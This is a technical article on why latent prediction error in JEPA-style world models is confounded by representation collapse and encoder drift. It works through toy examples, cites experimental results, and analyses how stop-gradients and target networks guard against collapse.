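# Encoder drift and representation collapse as confounds for latent-space prediction error

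## What latent prediction error measures and what can move it

A world model is a learned model of how an environment responds to an agent's actions. Planning systems for robots and games use world models to compare possible actions before taking one. Many recent world models predict a latent, which is a short vector of learned features, rather than the next camera image. The latent prediction error is the distance between the predicted latent and the one computed from the next image. Training reduces this error. After training, researchers and engineers often keep monitoring it, taking a low error as a sign that events are going as the model predicts and a jump as a sign that something unusual has happened or that the environment has changed.

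Latent prediction error is measured in a feature space that is itself learned during training. The error can be low because the features have lost information (representation collapse), and it can move because the network that computes the features has changed (encoder drift). Both can happen without any event in the environment.

### One transition

Take PushT, a common test task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block towards a target position on a flat surface. The agent receives an image o, takes an action a and receives the next image o′. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, describe a small model for data of this kind. Its encoder f, a network of about 5 million parameters, turns o into a latent of 192 numbers. Its predictor p, with about 10 million parameters, takes that latent and the action and forecasts the latent of the next image. Then o′ arrives, a target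 encoder turns it into the latent that the forecast should have matched, and a distance d scores the miss:

e = d( p(f(o), a), f_target(o′) )

In LeWorldModel, the target encoder f_target is f itself, and d is squared Euclidean distance. Other models use a slowly updated copy of the encoder as f_target to keep training stable. Researchers call both kinds self-predictive or joint-embedding models because they train on their own encoder's output rather than reconstructing the image. The best-known family is JEPA, the joint-embedding predictive architecture.

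Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, write essentially the same formula for video models. They point out that a large value may reflect a physical inconsistency, but also appearance, static content, motion or ordinary model error. This is because only o, a and o′ come from the world. The other four parts of the formula (f, p, f_target and d) belong to the model, and a change in any of them changes e.

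### Why compare features instead of pixels

Pixel error counts mistakes anywhere in the image. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the standard example, an agent that earns reward for prediction error while it watches moving leaves. No model will predict the leaves pixel by pixel, so the error stays high and the agent keeps collecting reward for watching something that doesn't matter to it. The paper proposes a feature space that represents only what the agent controls or what affects it.

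Pixel error can also be misleading in the opposite direction. Murphy (2025) notes in *Reinforcement Learning* that a model trained on pixels may neglect small moving objects, such as a ball, because getting the background right reduces the mean squared error more. This can happen even when the object matters and the background does not.

There is good experimental support for predicting latent features instead of pixels. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose only reward was prediction error, and compared several feature spaces on eight Atari games and Super Mario Bros. Raw pixels did badly in every game. Features from a network with random, fixed weights did surprisingly well. Across the full Atari suite, agents that used them collected more game reward than a randomly acting agent in 70% of the games.

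In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) explicitly treated latent prediction error as a measure of surprise. They recorded this error at each time step for V-JEPA, a video model of the JEPA family, and used it to pick the physically impossible video out of a pair. This method was correct 98% of the time on the IntPhys benchmark, where a comparable pixel predictor scored only marginally above untrained networks. On two harder benchmarks, V-JEPA scored 66% and 62%.

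In that protocol, one frozen model scores two nearly identical videos, and only the order of the two scores matters. Many other uses of prediction error require more than a correct ordering. *Worth Remembering* (2026) surveys several of them, including exploration rewards, rules for choosing which experiences to replay, and the detection of distribution shift in a deployed system through a related measure of surprise. A deployed detector has no matched pair, so it must compare today's score with last month's, and that comparison is valid only if the two scores mean the same thing.

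This selectivity also has a drawback, because information that the encoder discards cannot contribute to e. Garrido and colleagues explain that joint training lets the encoder keep predictable information and discard low-level detail. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, argues that this is appropriate because a latent should preserve what its role requires, rather than as much as possible. However, that role is usually prediction or control, so the encoder is not trained to keep whatever a future monitor might need.

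### An error with no fixed unit

Multiply every latent by a constant c. The old predictor no longer fits, but a simple adjustment repairs it: p_c(z, a) = c · p(z/c, a). The new predictor shrinks the incoming latent to its old size, makes the old forecast and stretches the result. The squared error becomes

‖c · p(f(o), a) − c · f_target(o′)‖² = c² · ‖p(f(o), a) − f_target(o′)‖²

With c = 10, an error of 0.25 turns into 25. With c = 0.1 it turns into 0.0025. The two models make the same forecasts about the block, and one has an error ten thousand times the other's. (If d is the mean absolute difference, which Hristov and colleagues use for one of their video models, the factor is c instead of c².)

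The scale of the latents affects comparisons between models. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) defines surprise for an outdoor robot as squared latent error and scores each model by its separation, the mean surprise on tampered clips minus the mean on plausible ones. Its table treats a higher separation as better, and the values on one validation set range from 0.039 to 0.120. Stretching the latents by a factor of 1.75 would produce the same ratio between those two values without the model learning anything more. The larger value may well reflect a better model, but a reader can't tell without the spread of each model's latents.

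Scale is only the simplest case. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *Social-JEPA* that if an encoder f and predictor p reach zero error, then for any invertible matrix A, the encoder A·f(o) and predictor A·p(A⁻¹z, a) also reach zero error. (Their formula has no action; a is added here.) The prediction loss therefore does not favor either pair. In practice, when they trained models separately on different views of the same environment, the resulting latent spaces differed by an approximately linear map, so separate training runs do settle in different coordinates.

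Rotating or reflecting the latent space does not change the squared error. Other changes of coordinates can change any nonzero error, and can even reverse the ranking of two transitions. Suppose a latent has two features, the position and speed of a cart. The predictor misses the position by 1 on one transition and the speed by 2 on another. The squared errors are 1 and 4, so the second transition looks more surprising. If the position feature is multiplied by 4 and the predictor is adjusted to match, its forecasts about the cart stay the same, but the squared errors become 16 and 4, so the first transition now looks more surprising.

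Squared error still depends on the scale of the latents when it is derived from probability. Burda and colleagues start from surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to what happened, and obtain squared error by assuming a Gaussian with fixed variance. If that variance is σ² in each direction, surprisal is the squared error divided by 2σ², plus a constant, so rescaling the latents without changing σ² changes the surprisal of every event. A common partial fix is the normalised error, which divides e by the variance of the target latents on the same data. This cancels c², but it does not undo the reversal in the cart example, because dividing both errors by the same number keeps their order.

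Hristov and colleagues sensibly compare raw error values only within a single model. This rule also excludes comparing an encoder's raw errors before and after further training, because for this purpose the further-trained encoder is a different model.

### What moves the error, and what holds it still

In a simplified version of the cart, the state is just its position s, and a push a moves it to s + a. The encoder outputs s, the predictor adds a, and the error is zero. If further training flips the encoder's sign so that it outputs −s, but leaves the predictor unchanged, the prediction becomes −s + a and the target becomes −s − a. The squared error rises to 4a², even though the cart behaves as before. The squared error is also 4a² if the original encoder and predictor are kept but the controls are reversed, so that a push a moves the cart to s − a. A monitor that records only e cannot distinguish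 the two cases.

The flip is an artificial example of a real problem. Burda and colleagues say that prediction error shifts over time in a learning agent because the predictor keeps training and because the features change as they are learned. They accept the first cause as part of the method and advise minimising the second. In a model with a separate target encoder, e also depends on the mismatch between the encoder and the target encoder, a slow copy that lags behind it.

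Even with every weight frozen, the average error depends on where the agent goes. Burda and colleagues observe that error is higher where the agent has spent less time and where the dynamics are complex. If the error averages 0.1 in one room and 0.5 in another, an agent that spends 90% of its time in the first room has a mean error of 0.14. If its policy changes and it splits its time evenly, the mean rises to 0.30, even though the average error in each room is the same as before.

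The opposite failure, in which e stays low although the environment has changed, is harder to notice and worse for a monitor. A door may jam in a room that the agent no longer enters, or the change may affect only a feature that the encoder discards. A predictor that receives several past frames may also infer the new dynamics from recent motion, without any training. *AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) reports a possible example from a maze task. The frozen model still planned well after the agent's mass was cut to a fifth or its damping was raised twentyfold, and the paper suggests that the model's three-frame history might be the reason. The experiment measured planning success, not e, but a predictor that adapts in this way need not show much extra error.

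Two of these mechanisms are the most harmful because ordinary training produces them and both can lead to a reassuringly low error. Representation collapse is a loss of information in the encoder, which makes prediction easy because little is left to predict. Encoder drift is a change over time in the latent that an encoder assigns to the same observation. After the environment changes, drift can remap the new observations until the old predictor fits again, which is called absorption. In the cart example, the flipped encoder and the reversed controls together give an error of exactly zero.

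In *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, Min, Li and colleagues (2026) removed the term in LeWorldModel's training loss that guards against collapse. Prediction error fell by four orders of magnitude, but success also fell on every control task.

### Changes in dynamics and changes in appearance

An environment can change in its dynamics or its appearance. A dynamics change alters the rule that takes the current state and action to the next state, as when friction increases, a block gets heavier or the controls are reversed. An appearance change alters only the rule that turns a state into an image, as when the light dims or a grey block becomes red. Wang and colleagues write that visual changes misalign the encoder, while changes in friction, mass or contact misalign the predictor. This distinction is useful for thinking about repairs, but e is a single number and can't show which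 part is at fault.

Maes and colleagues tested whether the error responds more to changes in dynamics than to changes in appearance. In three simulated environments, they teleported objects mid-trajectory and, separately, abruptly changed an object's colour. Teleportation raised the error significantly in all three, while the colour change had a weaker effect that did not reach significance. This is encouraging, but it does not show that colour has no effect. Hristov and colleagues report that colour changes produced substantial responses in the three action-conditioned models they tested, including LeWorldModel.

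Latent prediction error can even change in the wrong direction. On videos of colliding and sliding objects, Hristov and colleagues found that a hue shift throughout the clip lowered a V-JEPA 2 model's average error, and that repeating one still frame raised it above the error for the real, moving video. Both results are hard to reconcile with the assumption that stranger footage produces higher error.

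Sensor faults can also raise a world model's surprise, even when the dynamics stay the same. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) measures surprise as the divergence between the model's beliefs before and after an observation, and reports that surprise grows in proportion to the noise the experimenters inject.

*Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) explains why the ambiguity matters. If a large error comes from a change in the hidden state of the world, the model should loosen its old beliefs and give the new observation more weight, but if it comes from an anomaly in the observation, the model should give that observation less weight. A single large error is generally not enough to tell these causes apart, or to distinguish a lasting change from a passing outlier. Later errors can help identify an outlier, since a lasting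 change should keep producing them, but this test assumes that the model does not alter the errors while they accumulate.

### Noticing a change and acting well after it

An adapting agent changes its encoder and predictor during use, as its designers intend. Each time AdaJEPA, a world model built by Wang and colleagues, replans, it takes one gradient step on the five most recent transitions, adjusting only the last layers of the encoder and the predictor. On block shapes absent from training, this nearly doubled the planning success of the frozen model. It also reduced prediction error, as the updates are meant to do.

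The same update also destroys evidence that the world has changed, because the gradient step removes the error that would have revealed the change. Detecting change requires readings that stay comparable from one week to the next, which favours keeping parts of the model fixed, whereas adapting to the new conditions favours updating any part that improves the choice of actions.

A low e also doesn't mean that adaptation has worked. Min and colleagues split prediction error into a part common to all the actions available from a given state and a part that differs between actions. Across four model families and four tasks, the common part made up most of the error in 14 of 16 combinations. Yet in six of those 14, correcting only the action-specific part led to better choices than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error. An agent chooses between actions, so an error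 that shifts all of its options alike may have little effect on its choice. Adaptation should therefore be judged by how well the agent does its task. A detector's reading should rise when the world changes and stay put when only the model does. An e computed from networks that are still training cannot meet the second condition, because it changes as they train.

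## How a collapsed encoder makes prediction look easy

If a monitor's encoder has lost the relevant information, the monitor's prediction error may not rise when the world changes. Before the change, the low error will look like evidence of a good model.

### Why a constant encoder gets a perfect score

If an encoder outputs the same latent k for every image, and a predictor outputs k for every latent and action, then the forecast and the target are both k, and e is zero on every transition. Squared error cannot go below zero, so this useless pair minimises the loss exactly. A model that predicts pixels has no such solution, because its target comes from the camera. If it outputs one fixed image every time, its average squared error is at best the variance of the images.

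Training does not have to find the constant encoder in a single jump. Because squared error shrinks with the latents, an encoder with an error of 0.25 can halve its latents and reach 0.0625, halve them again and reach about 0.016, and so on. Each step lowers the loss, so gradient descent has a downhill path from a healthy encoder to a collapsed one. (This assumes that training can move the targets as freely as the forecasts. Stop-gradients and target networks restrict that movement.)

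The constant encoder is an extreme case among the many encoders that allow zero prediction loss. Rabby and Auer (2026), in *When Graph-JEPA Learns the Wrong Thing*, study a model that predicts the latent of a hidden part of a document from the visible parts. They prove that the loss reaches zero if the latent encodes only the category of the hidden part. If the visible parts determine the hidden one, the loss also reaches zero for some encoders that distinguish every document. The same reasoning applies to a world model, whose loss is zero whenever the predictor can compute the next latent exactly, regardless of how much information that latent contains.

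*Predictive Closure* (Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg, 2026) traces this freedom to the fact that the encoder produces both the predictor's input and its target, so the predictor adjusts to whatever the encoder produces. Training for accurate prediction alone does not require the encoder to preserve information about the state, so *I Act Therefore I Am* (Liu, Huang and Shi, 2026) adds a second term to the training objective that favours high-entropy latents, meaning latents that vary widely.

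### Three grades of collapse

Collapse is complete if the encoder maps all inputs to the same latent, dimensional if the latents vary along only a few of the available directions, and selective if the encoder drops particular facts. In all three cases the prediction error can be zero before a change, but the cases differ in what happens afterwards.

Suppose a puck lies on a flat surface at position (x, y), and a push (a, b) moves it to (x + a, y + b). The background has brightness u on the left and v on the right, both fixed within an episode but different between episodes. The latent can hold two numbers. The table gives the squared error on one transition for four encoders, each paired with a predictor that is exact until something changes.

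| Encoder output | Before any change | Table tilts, adding (1, 1) to every move | Table tilts, adding (1, −1) to every move | Left background brightens by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x, y): puck position | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0): complete collapse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (x + y, x + y): dimensional collapse | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| (u, v): selective collapse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Nobody could choose between these encoders from the first column of errors. After the change, the completely collapsed encoder gives no reading for anything. The dimensionally collapsed one exaggerates the first tilt fourfold and misses the second, because x + y stays on course when x gains 1 and y loses 1. The selectively collapsed one uses both of its directions fully, yet it detects only the change in brightness, which has nothing to do with the puck. (That error appears once, at the moment of brightening, because the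 predictor then carries the new value forward.)

If a linear encoder multiplies the state by a matrix W, and the change displaces the next state by δ from where it would have been, the squared error is ‖Wδ‖². This formula covers every case in the table. When W maps δ to zero, the error is zero, however large δ is.

The first encoder also loses information, because it discards the background. That is desirable for moving the puck, but it is a selective collapse for a monitor that should notice a failing lamp.

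### Complete collapse: near zero before and after

The clearest demonstration on an actual world model comes from Min and colleagues, who removed LeWorldModel's regulariser, the term that guards against collapse. Without it, the prediction error five model steps (25 environment steps) ahead was between 1.8 and 2.5 millionths on all four tasks. The table shows how often a planner reached its goal with each model. The planner samples candidate action sequences, predicts the latent each one leads to, and ranks them by how close that latent is to the goal's.

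| Task | Success with the healthy model | Success without the regulariser |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | 92% | 2% |
| TwoRoom (move an agent to a target position) | 88% | 40% |
| Reacher (move a jointed arm to a target pose) | 55.6% | 18% |
| Cube (move a block to a target position) | 74% | 48% |

The fall in error alone would not prove collapse, because shrinking every latent to a hundredth of its size would reduce the error about as much without losing information. But uniform shrinkage would not change the planner's choices, because it scales every candidate's distance to the goal by the same factor and so keeps the candidates in the same order. The drop in success therefore needs another explanation, and lost information is the obvious one.

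Min and colleagues call the comparison descriptive because the evaluations differ in size. Most of the success rates come from one seed of 50 episodes, while the healthy Reacher figure comes from a later evaluation with five seeds. The smallest gap, on Cube, is 26 points. If both Cube figures rest on 50 episodes, that gap has a standard error of about 9 points, so it is unlikely to be due to the chance selection of episodes. A collapsed model still succeeds at Cube almost half the time, perhaps because some information survives or because some goals are easy to reach even with poorly chosen plans. Min and colleagues also found that even the healthy model's distance to the goal barely predicted which candidate plan would bring the block closest, so the planner had less guidance to lose on this task.

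A monitor attached to a collapsed encoder would show a prediction error that stays near zero both in normal operation and after a change. Dividing the error by the variance of the targets does not help at exact collapse, because the normalised error is then zero divided by zero.

### Dimensional collapse: sensitive in a few directions

Complete collapse is easy to spot by looking at the latents, but an encoder that still varies with its input can pass a casual inspection while responding to very little. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) deliberately produced such an encoder in *JEPA Policy*. Their system learns robot manipulation by imitating expert demonstrations. It uses the current images to output the next actions and to predict the latent of the image 0.2 seconds ahead. The action loss, which penalises departures from the expert's actions, should discourage collapse, because the system could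 not produce the right actions if the encoder lost the positions of objects.

To test this, they set the weight of the action loss to zero and let future prediction alone train the encoder. After 220,000 steps, the effective rank of its output, roughly the number of directions in use, was 24 out of a possible 384, compared with 181 in the matched normal run. The share of the variance outside the 32 strongest directions fell from 17% to 0.14%. Latents from different samples pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.918, compared with 0.021 in the normal run.

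Prediction was easier for the collapsed model. Xu and colleagues checked how often the predictor's output was closer to the correct latent than to any other in a set of 256 candidates. This happened 52.5% of the time with the normal model and 97.6% with the collapsed one. An engineer who ran this check to confirm that forecasts depend on the input would have preferred the collapsed model. The experiment shows that training on future prediction alone can end in collapse, but it covers only one task and one training seed, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

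In a second experiment in the same paper, Xu and colleagues saved snapshots of four 50,000-step training runs. Within the first 1,000 steps, the future-prediction loss fell by 97.7%, and in every run the share of variance outside the 32 strongest directions dropped below 5%, their preset threshold for low rank. The spread then partly recovered. The paper does not describe these runs as lacking the action loss, so the 97.7% fall is not a result of the ablation. Still, the runs show that a steep early drop in error can coincide with a loss of directions, so such a drop is poor evidence that the predictor has learned the dynamics.

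The choice of divisor can also make prediction look easy. Xu and colleagues divide their squared error by the mean square of the target latent, which includes the part that all latents share. In the collapsed model, that shared part held 92% of the latents' energy (their average squared length). A predictor that always outputs the average latent therefore scores about 0.08, which looks good. Dividing by the variance around the average instead gives the same predictor a score of 1, which is appropriate for a forecast with no information.

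Under dimensional collapse, prediction error responds strongly to some changes and weakly or not at all to others, so testing a monitor with only one artificial disturbance can mislead. In the puck example, an engineer who tried only the first tilt would have concluded that the collapsed encoder was the most sensitive of the four.

### Selective collapse: the slow features win

An encoder can use every direction in its latent space and still lose the information that matters. *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (Sobal et al., 2022) gave the standard early example. Its videos show a dot on a square, and the action sets how far the dot moves between frames. The background is visual noise that either changes at every frame or stays the same throughout a video and differs between videos.

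They trained JEPA models on these videos with two different safeguards against collapse, VICReg and SimCLR. VICReg penalises latent features that vary too little or duplicate each other. SimCLR trains the model to distinguish the correct next latent from those of other videos. They then froze each model and trained a linear probe, a simple readout, to recover the dot's position. The probe worked well when the noise changed but failed when it was fixed, even after they had tried 100 random settings of the training parameters for each type and strength of noise.

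The safeguards did not help because an encoder can bring every term of the loss to zero by copying the fixed noise into the latent and ignoring the dot. The noise is the same in the next frame, so a predictor that returns its input unchanged has zero error. Every latent feature varies as much as VICReg requires because the noise differs between videos, and no feature duplicates another because the noise values are independent. The latents vary in all directions, so their overall spread does not reveal this kind of collapse.

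A further experiment used three dots in separate colour channels. The actions controlled one dot, another moved at random, and the third stayed still within each video. An ideal representation for control would keep the controlled and stationary dots. The VICReg model kept the stationary dot, which the probe located with an error of 0.066, where the side of the square is 1. Its error for the controlled dot was 0.277, little better than always guessing the centre (0.304) and worse than using a network with random weights (0.235). The SimCLR model did somewhat better on the controlled dot, with an error of 0.193, compared with 0.025 for the stationary one. A model trained to reconstruct the image located both, with errors of 0.021 and 0.026, so a network could learn both positions from the images.

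Sobal and colleagues warned that toy data might not represent larger models, but later work suggests that the problem is wider. In *Contrast encodes inductive bias*, Gulati and Nemenman (2026) reproduced the failure with the SimCLR version, then found it in a different method trained on video of a real pendulum with added noise. They plotted the two-dimensional latents. Without added noise, the latents formed a ring that followed the pendulum's angle. With fixed noise, the ring broke into separate clusters, one for each recording, and the angle was no longer readable across recordings. Using more or longer recordings did not help. The failure went away when they trained the model to tell frames of the same recording apart, because the fixed noise does not help with that task. Levy and colleagues also cite a 2026 world model of the video game Pong that encoded the slowly changing score and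 suppressed the ball.

Slow noise is only one kind of easy target. Rabby and Auer trained their model on 57,903 scientific articles, each divided into parts such as its claim, method and result. The model predicted the latent of one hidden part from the others, and they used each prediction to search for the right article. A perfect search would have recovered about 14.4 bits of information. Averaging the visible parts' input features recovered 14.28 bits, but the trained model recovered 0.00. The type of part hidden accounted for 99.61% of the variance in the model's latents, and the article it came from accounted for 0.39%. The latents still had an effective rank between 18 and 47, and a probe could predict an article's research field from them with 87% accuracy. In one later run with a regression loss, the training error reached 1.9 × 10⁻²⁵ while the model recovered only 2.1% of the available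 information.

A monitor built on a slow-feature encoder would raise a false alarm when someone moved a lamp and show nothing when the robot's controls failed.

### An unpredictable feature can survive

Levy and colleagues argue that ranking the features of a scene by predictability is an unreliable way for an engineer to work out what the monitor would miss, because the ranking treats each feature separately. It would work if encoders followed a simple rule, such as keeping what is slow or predictable and dropping the rest.

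Their example is a traffic light that changes colour at random. Keeping it in the latent adds an error, since nothing in the present image predicts its next colour. But its current colour determines whether a waiting cyclist will ride or stop, so dropping the light adds an error on the cyclist. Whether the light is worth keeping depends on whether the cyclist is in the latent too. Levy and colleagues express this as a choice between sets of features. Write Y_t(S) for the values at time t of all the features in a set S. Among the sets that fit the latent's capacity, an ideally trained encoder represents one that maximises

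I( Y_t(S) ; Y_{t+1}(S) )

This is the mutual information between the set's present and next values, or how much knowing the present values reduces uncertainty about the next ones. Levy and colleagues call the selected set the predictive closure.

They tested the idea with synthetic images that contained two photographs and a light that could be either of two colours. At each step, a new photograph replaced one of the two. With probability q, the light's colour determined which one was replaced, and otherwise the choice was random. The light's next colour was always random. As q increased, a probe recovered the light's colour from the latent more accurately, although the colour was no easier to predict.

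The theory agrees with the earlier results on fixed and changing noise. A background that never changes adds no prediction error, while one that changes at random adds a great deal and doesn't help predict anything else. The theory explains the three dots less well. The predictor received the controlled dot's action, so that dot's next position was also predictable, and keeping it should have added almost no error. The theory allows an encoder to drop the dot but doesn't explain why it would. Gulati and Nemenman suggest that the reason is that moving variables are much harder to learn than stationary ones. The theory doesn't account for this difficulty because it describes ideally trained encoders.

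In another experiment, Levy and colleagues trained encoders on images containing two independent pairs of photographs, with a latent too small to represent both pairs. When they made one pair more predictable, the encoder represented it better and the other pair worse, although the other pair had not changed. They point out that adding sensors for an independent, highly predictable process could displace features of the original observations in the same way. For example, if a builder adds a clock display to the camera's view and retrains the model on site, the monitor may become worse at tracking the robot arm.

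These experiments used artificial images and a latent of only three numbers, and they tested the direction of each effect, not its size in a large model. They refute the rule that unpredictable features always disappear, but finding out which features a particular encoder has kept requires measuring that encoder.

### Changes that produce no error

Any monitor that uses latent prediction error e is limited by the fact that the next image o′ enters e only through its latent, f_target(o′). If an action leads to a different image under the new rules than it would have under the old ones, but both images have the same latent, e is the same in both cases. Lowering the alarm threshold, averaging over more transitions or training a better predictor on the same latents will not reveal the difference.

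Some changes in information the encoder discards still affect prediction error indirectly. Suppose the encoder drops a robot's battery level but keeps its position. A failing battery will eventually slow the robot, and the error will rise because the slowdown affects its position.

Even that is not guaranteed, as the traffic light example shows. Suppose the light is +1 or −1 at random, and the cyclist's next move equals the light's current value. With an encoder that keeps both the light and the cyclist, the average squared error is 1, all of it from the light's unpredictable next colour. If the rule reverses and the cyclist's move becomes the opposite of the light's value, each forecast of the cyclist misses by 2, and the average squared error rises to 5. Now suppose the encoder keeps the cyclist and drops the light. The predictor can't tell which move comes next, so its best forecast is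 0 and the average squared error is 1. After the rule reverses, the moves are just as unpredictable from the latent and the error is still 1, even though the latent includes the cyclist, whose behaviour has changed completely.

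## What stop-gradients and target networks prevent

Stop-gradients and target networks make it harder for an encoder to collapse by shrinking its latents. A stop-gradient treats the target latent as a constant when computing the gradient, so training cannot lower the loss by moving the target directly. A target network is a second copy of the encoder that supplies the targets, and its weights slowly follow those of the first.

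Stop-gradients and target networks became popular through work on images. In 2020, Grill and colleagues introduced BYOL (Bootstrap Your Own Latent), which trains a network to predict the latent that a slowly updated copy of itself produces for another view of the same image. In 2021, Chen and He introduced SimSiam, which drops the slow copy but keeps the stop-gradient and the predictor. Neither loss rules out a constant encoder, yet both methods learn useful features, so the way training moves the weights must explain why the encoders don't collapse.

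### One training step under three rules

In a simple example, an encoder maps an observation o to the latent w·o, and a predictor multiplies that latent by p, where w and p are single weights. The observation goes from o = 1 to o′ = 2, and training starts at w = 1 and p = 1. The prediction is 1, the target is 2 and the squared error is 1. A perfect predictor would have p = 2. The table shows the result of one gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1.

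| Rule | New w | New p | New forecast | New target | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 0.8 | 1.2 | 0.96 | 1.6 | 0.41 |
| Stop-gradient | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 2.4 | 0.92 |
| Slow target network | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.44 | 2.004 | 0.32 |

With a full gradient, w affects the error in two ways. Raising w raises the forecast, which contributes −2 to the gradient, but it also moves the target further away, which contributes +4. The sum is positive, so w falls and the latents shrink. The stop-gradient removes the +4, so w rises. The target network also makes w rise, but its target comes from a separate weight that has moved only 1% of the way from 1 to 1.2.

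The last two rows use the same encoder and predictor, but their errors differ by a factor of almost three because only one of the targets has caught up with the encoder.

The target still changes under a stop-gradient, because training recomputes it after every step. In the second row, it rises from 2 to 2.4. The latents can also shrink under a stop-gradient. For example, if training starts at p = 3, the forecast of 3 is too high, and the encoder can lower it by shrinking the latents. One step reduces w from 1 to 0.4, and the next target falls from 2 to 0.8. If training starts at p = 2, the forecast already equals the target, so nothing changes.

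The difference between the rules holds more generally. With a full gradient and linear networks (and no action), multiplying the encoder's weights by c multiplies the loss L by c². It follows that training in very small steps shrinks the sum of the squared encoder weights at the rate 4L. The encoder therefore keeps shrinking as long as any error remains, however good the predictor is. With a stop-gradient, the one-weight encoder obeys a different rule:

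d(w²)/dt = −2p · ∂L/∂p

The right-hand side is zero whenever p minimises the loss. So an encoder with an optimal predictor keeps its size.

### Why an optimal predictor preserves the encoder

*Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, Guo et al., 2022) proves the corresponding result for latents with many features. The environment has a finite number of states and the agent follows a fixed policy, so the actions do not appear separately. The encoder is a matrix Φ in which each row is one state's latent, a vector of k numbers. The predictor is a k × k matrix P, so the rows of ΦP are the forecasts.

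The proof tracks the matrix ΦᵀΦ, where each column of Φ holds the values of one latent feature across all states. The diagonal entries of ΦᵀΦ are the squared lengths of these columns, and the off-diagonal entries are the inner products between them. If one feature shrinks to zero or two features become identical, ΦᵀΦ loses rank.

Let G be the derivative of the loss with respect to the forecasts ΦP, with the targets treated as constants. For squared error, each row of G is proportional to the average miss from one state. By the chain rule, the gradient for the predictor is ΦᵀG and the gradient for the encoder is GPᵀ. If the predictor is optimal, its gradient is zero:

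ΦᵀG = 0

This is the usual property of a least-squares fit, whose remaining errors are uncorrelated with its inputs. Training moves the encoder in the direction −GPᵀ, so

Φᵀ(dΦ/dt) = −(ΦᵀG)Pᵀ = 0

The rate of change of ΦᵀΦ is this product plus its transpose, so it is also zero. Every column of Φ moves at right angles to all the columns, including itself, so the columns' lengths and the angles between them never change, and two features that start out different cannot merge. Tang and colleagues show that the same argument covers absolute error and a slightly modified cosine similarity.

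### Where each assumption enters

The stop-gradient removes the term in the encoder's update that comes from the target side of the loss. With a full gradient, that term remains, and an optimal predictor does not cancel it.

Tang and colleagues checked both requirements in simulation. They generated 100 random environments, gave the encoder two features with perpendicular columns, and measured the cosine similarity between the columns during training. With a stop-gradient and an exactly optimal predictor, the columns stayed close to perpendicular, as expected. With a full gradient and the optimal predictor, the columns began to line up. The same happened with a stop-gradient when random noise was added to the predictor, so the stop-gradient was not enough on its own.

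Predictor optimality is the assumption that practice is least likely to meet. The theorem requires the best possible predictor for the current encoder at every moment, but a real predictor learns by gradient steps while the encoder keeps changing. Tang and colleagues suggest that the assumption may hold approximately because the predictor is often a smaller network and can learn faster. They also point out that the BYOL and SimSiam papers had both noticed the importance of a near-optimal predictor. In a further simulation, more noise in the predictor produced a stronger tendency to collapse, so the protection seems to weaken gradually as the predictor gets worse. (A sudden change in the environment can make a good predictor a bad one, which matters for agents that keep training.)

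The proof also assumes infinitely small training steps. Suppose that a step of size η moves the encoder from Φ to Φ + ηΔ. Because Δ is at right angles to the columns of Φ, the new matrix of inner products is

ΦᵀΦ + η²ΔᵀΔ

The added term cannot remove a direction, but it can lengthen the columns along one shared direction so much that they all end up nearly parallel. Tang and colleagues tried learning rates from 0.01 to 10, with fewer steps at higher rates to keep the total step size equal, and found that the columns became more alike as the rate increased. When the columns are nearly parallel, the latents keep their rank, but almost all their variance lies along one direction, so a monitor that uses them misses the same changes it would miss under dimensional collapse.

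Finally, the argument depends on linearity, because the cancellation requires the encoder's gradient to be the predictor's error multiplied by a fixed matrix. In a deep encoder, changing one weight shifts the latents of many images in different ways, so the cancellation is no longer exact.

### Actions and slow targets

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, extended the theorem to a setting closer to a world model. Their linear encoder reads a window of recent observations and actions, and their linear predictor also receives the next action. The target can come from the current encoder with a stop-gradient, which they call a detached target, or from a target network whose weights are an exponential moving average (EMA) of the encoder's. If φ stands for the encoder's weights and φ̄ for the target network's, each update sets

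φ̄ ← τφ̄ + (1 − τ)φ

where τ lies between 0 and 1. Setting τ = 0 copies the encoder at every update and gives the detached target. The example with one weight used τ = 0.99. (Some software gives the name τ to the other coefficient, so a setting of 0.01 there may mean 0.99 here.)

The theorem holds for both kinds of target. Its proof assumes only that the gradient treats the target as a constant and that the predictor is optimal for that target, so it doesn't depend on the EMA being slow. A slow target therefore protects the encoder no better than a detached one in the linear theory.

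A slow target does delay the movement of the targets. Suppose the encoder jumps to new weights and then stays there. Each update multiplies the gap between the target network and the encoder by τ, so a fraction τⁿ of the gap remains after n updates. Half of it remains when

n = ln 2 / (−ln τ)

If the encoder instead moves at a steady speed, the target network soon moves at the same speed and trails the encoder by τ/(1 − τ) updates.

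| τ | Half-life of a gap, in updates | Lag behind a steadily moving encoder, in updates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 999 |

For an agent that makes ten updates a second, the target network's half-life is about 7 seconds at τ = 0.99 and 69 seconds at τ = 0.999. At these settings, the target network can't be a fixed reference for comparing this week's errors with last week's, because it will have drifted almost as far as the encoder.

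In one simulation, Tang and colleagues froze the target network at its random initial weights. The encoder still captured more about the environment's transitions than it had at the start, but the improvement was much smaller and less steady than with a moving target.

### What happened in trained agents

Ni and colleagues first tested the theorem on two small classical problems, one where an underpowered car has to climb a hill and one where an agent carries loads without seeing its full state. They trained linear encoders with two features from 100 random starting points. The cosine similarity between the encoder's two columns stayed several orders of magnitude lower with detached or EMA targets than with a full gradient.

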